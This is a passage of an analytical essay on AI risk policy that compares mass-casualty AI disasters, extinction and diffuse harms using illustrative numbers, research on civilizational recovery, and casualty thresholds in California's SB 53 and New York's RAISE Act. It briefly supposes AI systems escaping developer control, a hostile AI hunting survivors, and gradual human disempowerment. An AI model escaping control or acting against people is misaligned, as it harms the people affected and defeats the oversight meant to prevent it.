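If catastrophe aversion is mistaken, a mass-casualty AI disaster is still as bad as all the deaths it causes, which in the four-outcome example is 8 million expected deaths. But it no longer counts for more than diffuse harms with the same expected toll. With an aversion exponent of 1.2, the disaster counted 2.5 times as much as the scattered deaths when we scored total deaths, and 60 times as much when we scored events. With an exponent of 1, the two count the same. A government then has to choose between them by asking how likely each harm is and how many deaths its money can prevent.

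### Choosing between a disaster and diffuse harms

Suppose a government has $10 billion and can afford one of four programmes, each aimed at one of the four outcomes:

- **Product testing** for medical chatbots and driving systems prevents 15% of the scattered deaths.
- **DNA screening**, which checks orders for synthetic DNA, lowers the chance of the mass-casualty disaster, here an AI-assisted pandemic, from 1% to 0.9%.
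- **Control research** lowers the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.095%.
- **Fertility research** halves the chance that births end, from 0.1% to 0.05%.

The table uses invented figures to show what each programme achieves. The scores in the third column are total deaths raised to the power of 1.2, with all the scattered deaths set at 1.

| Programme | Expected deaths prevented | Catastrophe-averse score prevented | Expected lives saved, counting 10^17 future lives |
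|---|---|---|---|
| Product testing | 1.2 million | 0.18 | 1.2 million |
| DNA screening | 800,000 | 0.25 | 800,000 |
| Control research | 400,000 | 0.20 | 5 trillion |
| Fertility research | 0 | 0 | 50 trillion |

A catastrophe-neutral person chooses product testing, a catastrophe-averse person chooses DNA screening, and someone who counts future lives chooses fertility research. Extinction is the worst of the four outcomes on every view, but nobody chooses control research because in this example the money does too little to prevent extinction.

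The neutral person's choice could easily change. Product testing costs about $8,300 per death prevented and DNA screening $12,500. Screening would come first if it removed more than 15% of the pandemic risk, if the chance of a pandemic were above 1.5%, or if the programme cost less than about $6.7 billion. Without catastrophe aversion, the order therefore depends on facts that are hard to find out, and diffuse harms don't necessarily come first.

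Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest recent attempt to rank AI's risks. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds between which the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would have catastrophic results within five years, both if governments and organisations carry on as they are and if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With such efforts, the average estimate fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for reckless competition between developers. For inequality and unemployment, it was still 11%.

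This is only weak evidence about which risks are easiest to reduce. The researchers did not describe the efforts or estimate their cost, so the experts may have imagined very different policies. A risk that starts higher can also fall further. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they ranked risks by how dangerous they seem rather than by the costs and benefits of dealing with them.

A count of deaths also misses much of what people fear from diffuse harms. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the disruption of people's agency and economic dignity at work. They cite a study in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared. Such losses add little to expected deaths. To include them, a government has to measure lost livelihoods and lost lives in a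 common unit, such as money or years of good life, and it has to count the livelihoods lost by a disaster's survivors in the same way.

People may also underestimate diffuse harms because they are harder to see. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about harms that build up through everyday use of AI, and argues that these harms deserve sustained attention, as existential risks do. If officials are missing such harms, they should raise their estimates of the harm, but that isn't a reason to give the victims more weight.

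### Further deaths that a large disaster would cause

A large disaster could deserve a premium because it causes deaths that scattered accidents don't, through overwhelmed hospitals, famine and the collapse of governments. A catastrophe-neutral person already counts these deaths, but someone has to estimate how many there would be.

Some disasters could kill billions of people without killing everyone. Shulman and Thornley cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine that kills 5.5 billion people in expectation, because smoke from burning cities would lower temperatures and rainfall for years. Shulman expects a lower risk of severe cooling and more success in feeding people than Rodriguez does, but still puts the expected casualties in the billions. Some scientists doubt that the effect on the climate would be so severe.

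In a study of whether the collapse of civilization would soon lead to human extinction, Rodriguez considers a pandemic that kills half the world's population but doesn't damage the climate or power lines. Some specialists she cites think that losses of that size or even smaller would probably cause civilization to collapse, because modern supply chains are efficient but fragile. She and most of the experts she spoke with thought it extremely unlikely that food, water and power systems would all fail everywhere. If they did, she expects that only several tens of millions of people would survive indefinitely, by hunting, gathering and subsistence farming.

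If the total failure she describes followed the first 800 million deaths, about 7 billion more people could die. An 11% chance of this would double the disaster's expected death toll, and a 1% chance would raise it by about 9%. She considers a worldwide failure exceedingly unlikely after half of humanity has died, so it should be less likely still after a tenth has, unless the disaster also destroys infrastructure. An AI-enabled attack on power grids might therefore deserve more weight than a pandemic that directly kills as many people.

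Some effects of a large disaster weaken the case for preventing it rather than the same number of scattered deaths. Rodriguez mentions an argument that the Black Death left surviving Europeans with up to twice the resources they had before. A famous disaster may also attract help that the victims of scattered accidents don't get. Scattered deaths also do further harm by leaving families without a parent or an income. A fair comparison counts these effects on both sides, and we shouldn't assume it will always favour preventing the disaster.

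### The chance that survivors never recover

The other possible source of a premium is permanent collapse. If humanity might never recover from a disaster, its expected loss is

p(D + rF),

where p is the probability of the disaster, D is the number of deaths, r is the chance that humanity never recovers, and F is the number of future lives lost if it doesn't. When r is zero, this is just the expected number of deaths. The lost future outweighs the deaths when rF is greater than D, or in other words when r is greater than D/F.

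The table applies the formula to a disaster that kills 800 million people. The last three columns show how many times as bad the disaster is as scattered deaths with the same expected toll, assuming those deaths do not threaten the future.

| Future lives lost (F) | r at which the lost future outweighs the deaths | Premium if r = 0.1% | Premium if r = 1% | Premium if r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
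| 10 billion | 8% | 1.01 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| 50 billion | 1.6% | 1.06 | 1.63 | 7.25 |
| 10^17 | 8 in a billion | 125,000 | 1.25 million | 12.5 million |

The size of the future matters far more here than the chance of recovery. Someone who expects 10 billion future lives, or who expects more but gives them little weight, can mostly ignore permanent collapse unless r is at least several percent. Someone who expects 10^17 has to take it into account, because nobody could show that the chance of permanent collapse after 800 million deaths is below 8 in a billion. For the 50 billion lives in Thorstad's model, the result depends on whether r is closer to 0.1% or 10%, so evidence about recovery could change the decision.

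Humanity can survive a disaster but never recover, for example if the survivors' descendants live by subsistence farming until a natural disaster ends the species. Greaves would call an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and she suggests 90% or 50% as possible cut-offs. A disaster that kills 800 million people and has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse falls far short of both. Yet if the future holds 10^17 lives, the expected loss from that 1% chance is more than a million times the 800 million deaths. A policy that covers only events above Greaves's cut-off would leave out disasters that the lost-future argument treats as enormously important.

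### Evidence on collapse and recovery

The evidence on r is thin. 80,000 Hours writes in its introduction to the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that no university has a department for the subject and that governments have little incentive to plan for a world in which their country may no longer exist.

In her work on direct extinction, Rodriguez considers it exceedingly unlikely that humanity would die out within about a generation of a disaster that killed 50% of people and left infrastructure intact. She thinks extinction would be very unlikely after a disaster that killed 90%, wrecked much of the infrastructure and severely changed the climate, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% of people died, leaving 800,000. She thinks it would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The mass-casualty disaster in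 the four-outcome example would leave 7.2 billion people alive.

Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and all of them would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the chance that all of them die out rises to 45%, but she finds it implausible that such a large group would be so likely to die out.

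This calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others', and Rodriguez points out that it underestimates the risk if that is false. Droughts and local conflicts would affect groups separately, but some AI disasters might not. A hostile AI system that kept operating after the initial attack could pursue every group at once, and an engineered pathogen that persisted in animals could keep infecting them. Her estimates therefore apply less well to disasters like these, which continue to threaten survivors.

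Rodriguez also wrote a draft in 2019 and 2020 on whether survivors would regain modern technology, and posted it more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She imagines that people lose both industry and farming. She expects farming to return, since it began independently in several places once the climate became stable. Industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. It may have needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention, or Rome and Song dynasty China may have nearly industrialized much earlier.

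Survivors would have books, scrap metal and machines to take apart, but fewer easily reached natural resources. Rodriguez's best guess for the recovery time was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000. She assumed that only natural threats could end humanity in the meantime, with a chance of about 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, the risk of extinction is about 0.01% if recovery takes a century and a few percent if it takes tens of thousands of years. She concluded that the chance of recovery was between 97% and 99.99%.

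Those odds put the chance of failure between 0.01% and 3% once civilization has collapsed. Multiplying that by the chance that the disaster causes a collapse gives r. If an 800-million-death disaster has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide collapse, and a collapse has a 3% chance of being permanent, r is 0.3%. This would make the disaster only 4% worse than the scattered deaths if there are 10 billion future lives, but 375,000 times as bad if there are 10^17.

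Ord's estimates for nuclear war, which Shulman and Thornley cite, suggest a higher figure. The 5% and 0.1% given earlier imply that a full-scale nuclear war would have about a 2% chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential. Such a war would probably kill billions, though, so 2% is likely too high for a disaster that kills 800 million.

We can't reliably work out r in the same way for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley also cite a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes, in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. We can learn little about recovery from this ratio of one in five, because a pathogen that killed everyone directly would count towards both figures, even if humanity was sure to recover from any pandemic with survivors.

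*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), cites Rodriguez for the claim that permanent collapse has an extremely low probability. Her work doesn't support a claim that strong. Her study of direct extinction doesn't cover long stagnation, and she has become more pessimistic about stagnation since writing her draft. Her main worry is extreme global warming, which could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers and last for hundreds of thousands of years. The chapter also defines catastrophic risks as those that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and allow eventual recovery. This definition sets r at zero, but when a disaster begins, nobody will know whether it meets the definition.

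A commenter on the online forum post *Fruit picking as an existential risk* worries that people concerned with existential risk treat recovery from a catastrophe as trivial over long enough periods without much argument, even though many people who have studied the question think it could be very hard. The commenter also suggests that the harder part may come later, when a rebuilt society has to develop technology beyond what its predecessors left behind.

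This objection points to a gap in the formula. A society that regains our technology also regains our weapons and has to get through the same dangerous period again, perhaps with less coal and metal within easy reach. Suppose that humanity now has a 50% chance of a long and good future, and that after a disaster and a full recovery it would have a 45% chance. The disaster would then destroy a tenth of the future's expected value even though r is zero. The chance could also rise, because people who remembered the disaster might handle dangerous technology more carefully. In the lost-future argument, r should therefore stand for the fraction of the future's expected value that the disaster destroys, which depends only partly on Rodriguez's odds of regaining technology.

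### How smaller harms might lead to collapse

The comparison so far assumes that only the clustered disaster could destroy the future. If diffuse harms could too, they may not rank below it. Suppose the clustered disaster has a 1% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 0.3% chance (r) of causing permanent collapse. Its overall chance of causing permanent collapse is then 3 in 100,000. Diffuse AI harms that are certain to happen would threaten the future just as much if they had a 3 in 100,000 chance of causing permanent collapse.

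Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" route to existential catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until some further event causes a collapse from which there is no recovery. Most writing on the subject assumes a "decisive" route, in which a very powerful AI system causes one sudden catastrophe. Ord explicitly uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, not for a combination of events that is bad overall.

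Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that can't persuade people its warnings are genuine will struggle to respond to an attack on the grid. In a society this fragile, even a modest shock could set off failures that spread from one system to the next.

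Kasirzadeh shows that such a route is conceivable, but she doesn't estimate its probability, and her account still needs a triggering event. In the formula, the accumulated harms mainly raise r, because they leave a society unable to survive a shock that a healthy one would survive. They probably raise D as well, since a distrusted government will save fewer people. Work on propaganda or unemployment could therefore make a later disaster less dangerous, and that benefit would add to whatever the work does for people in the meantime.

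*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might slowly and permanently lose control of the future, possibly without a shock or many early deaths. As AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government, institutions depend less on human workers, customers and voters, and gradually stop serving people's interests.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that both accounts are unlikely to unfold as described. He argues that they include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that slows them down. People in these scenarios put up no serious opposition, whereas in the past people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and governments have responded. This is a good objection to treating collapse as the natural result of present trends. But Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself provoke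 major social conflict, so resistance might prevent a collapse or might cause one in an already weakened society.

No one has shown whether the probability of the accumulative route reaches 3 in 100,000. A person who expects a future of 10^17 lives therefore can't assume that clustered disasters deserve priority over diffuse harms. Small probabilities give clustered disasters their huge premium and could give diffuse harms one too.

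### Casualty thresholds in law

Lawmakers have already had to decide which AI harms count as catastrophic. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the kinds of incident that count, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

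New York's RAISE Act at first used a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. The amended version, which AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* dates to March 2026, has California's threshold of more than 50 people and requires that the harm come from a single incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

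The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI builds on "systemic risk" as defined in the EU's AI Act. The definition covers harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread on a large scale. It does not require a minimum number of deaths or that the harm come from a single incident.

In their survey, Saeri and colleagues used a much higher threshold than the American laws do. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts considered harm over five years, whether or not it came from one event. The 8 million scattered deaths would therefore count as a catastrophe in the survey if they happened within five years, but not under the laws in California and New York. Those laws would cover a chemical attack that killed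 51 people with a model's help, which would be too small to count in the survey.

These differences can make estimates of "catastrophic" AI risk misleading. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changes. Financial losses alone could meet the threshold, so these estimates can't be read as the chance of a million deaths. At $7 million per life, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

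### What could justify a single-incident condition

Counting expected deaths can't justify requiring that the deaths occur in a single event. If a chatbot contributes to 5,000 separate suicides, the victims lose as much as 5,000 people killed in a single attack.

Catastrophe aversion doesn't justify leaving out deaths that occur in separate incidents. If it scores total deaths, a predictable 50 deaths are equally bad whether or not they share a cause. If it scores each event separately, it does favour preventing large incidents. But when each event's death toll is raised to the power of 1.2, one incident with 50 deaths counts only about 2.2 times as much as 50 separate deaths, which supports giving separate deaths less weight but still counting them.

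The lost-future argument doesn't directly support a threshold of 50 deaths, because 50 deaths don't threaten humanity's survival. It fits the list of incidents better, because if a model helps someone make a chemical weapon or escapes its developer's control, a later model might do the same on a far larger scale. An incident with 50 deaths could then be a valuable warning. But an escape that killed nobody could be just as informative, so on this reasoning lawmakers should care more about what the model did than about how many people died.

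The best reasons are administrative, and the simplest is that harm must be traceable to be reported. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an incident report in New York must give the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison, developers have 72 hours to report in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A developer can file such a report after a cyberattack, but not for a slight rise in deaths from missed diagnoses, which may appear only in national statistics years later and which nobody can trace to particular conversations.

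Causation is also harder to prove for diffuse harms. Investigators can much more easily examine what a model did before one explosion than work out its part in thousands of separate deaths. Goodwin notes that California's definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. An earlier version of New York's bill was narrower still, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

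Insurance and liability provide another reason. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and must pay $7 million for each death it causes. A product that kills 100 people a year in separate accidents costs it $700 million a year. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people at once would cause the same number of deaths on average, but the developer could pay only $50 billion of the $700 billion in damages, so its expected cost is $50 million a year, a fourteenth as much. Insurers have a similar problem. They can set premiums for many independent claims because the total is predictable, but a single enormous claim can bankrupt them.

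Even a catastrophe-neutral government therefore has a reason to regulate potential large accidents more strictly in advance, because the threat of paying damages does less to prevent such accidents. This would justify a threshold based on what developers and their insurers can afford. The $1 billion figure roughly fits the smallest of the large developers that SB 53 covers, whose annual revenue is just over $500 million, but it is much too low for the largest. Fifty deaths at $7 million each come to $350 million, which many of these companies could pay.

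Neither reason shows that the law should ignore diffuse harms. For these harms, a government could require developers to report yearly statistics instead of reporting incidents within days, and could set safety standards for products whose individual failures are hard to trace. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many organisations share responsibility for a risk, none of them may accept that responsibility. This is especially likely for harms that nobody can trace to a single incident, so if one law leaves them out, it is more important that another covers them.

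The wording also matters for harms with one cause but scattered victims. The hidden flaw described earlier would kill 80 million people in separate accidents, which may or may not count as a "single incident". An earlier draft of SB 53 referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The longer phrase might have made it easier to treat the flaw as one catastrophe. If the aim is to cover losses too large for a developer to pay, the law should cover the deaths caused by the flaw, because all the claims would be against the same company.

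### If catastrophe aversion is right

If catastrophe aversion can be defended, a mass-casualty disaster ranks close to extinction, at least for people who are only mildly averse. In the four-outcome example, extinction kills ten times as many people as the disaster but is a tenth as likely. The disaster's score is therefore 10^(1−γ) times that of extinction, whether we score total deaths or events. With an exponent γ of 1.2, that is 63%. A government that accepted this exponent would have to spend on preventing AI-assisted pandemics even if humanity was certain to recover from them, and would need a strong practical reason to fund only work on extinction.

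Stronger aversion widens the gap between the disaster and extinction again. With an exponent of 2, the disaster is only 10% as bad as extinction, although it is 100 times as bad as the scattered deaths. By comparison, someone who counts 10^17 future lives and puts r at 0.3% would consider the disaster about 3% as bad as extinction, or less than a ten-millionth as bad if they were certain of recovery.

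The views also differ on how best to prepare for a disaster. Suppose a government can either halve the chance of the pandemic or stockpile enough masks and vaccines to halve its death toll. A catastrophe-neutral person who counts only deaths is indifferent, since each option saves 4 million people in expectation. A catastrophe-averse person with an exponent of 1.2 prefers the stockpile, because halving the toll cuts the disaster's expected score by 56%, while halving the chance cuts it by 50%. Someone who cares mainly about the lost future might prefer to spend the money on seed stores and repair manuals, even if they saved nobody during the pandemic, provided they more than halved the chance that survivors never rebuild.
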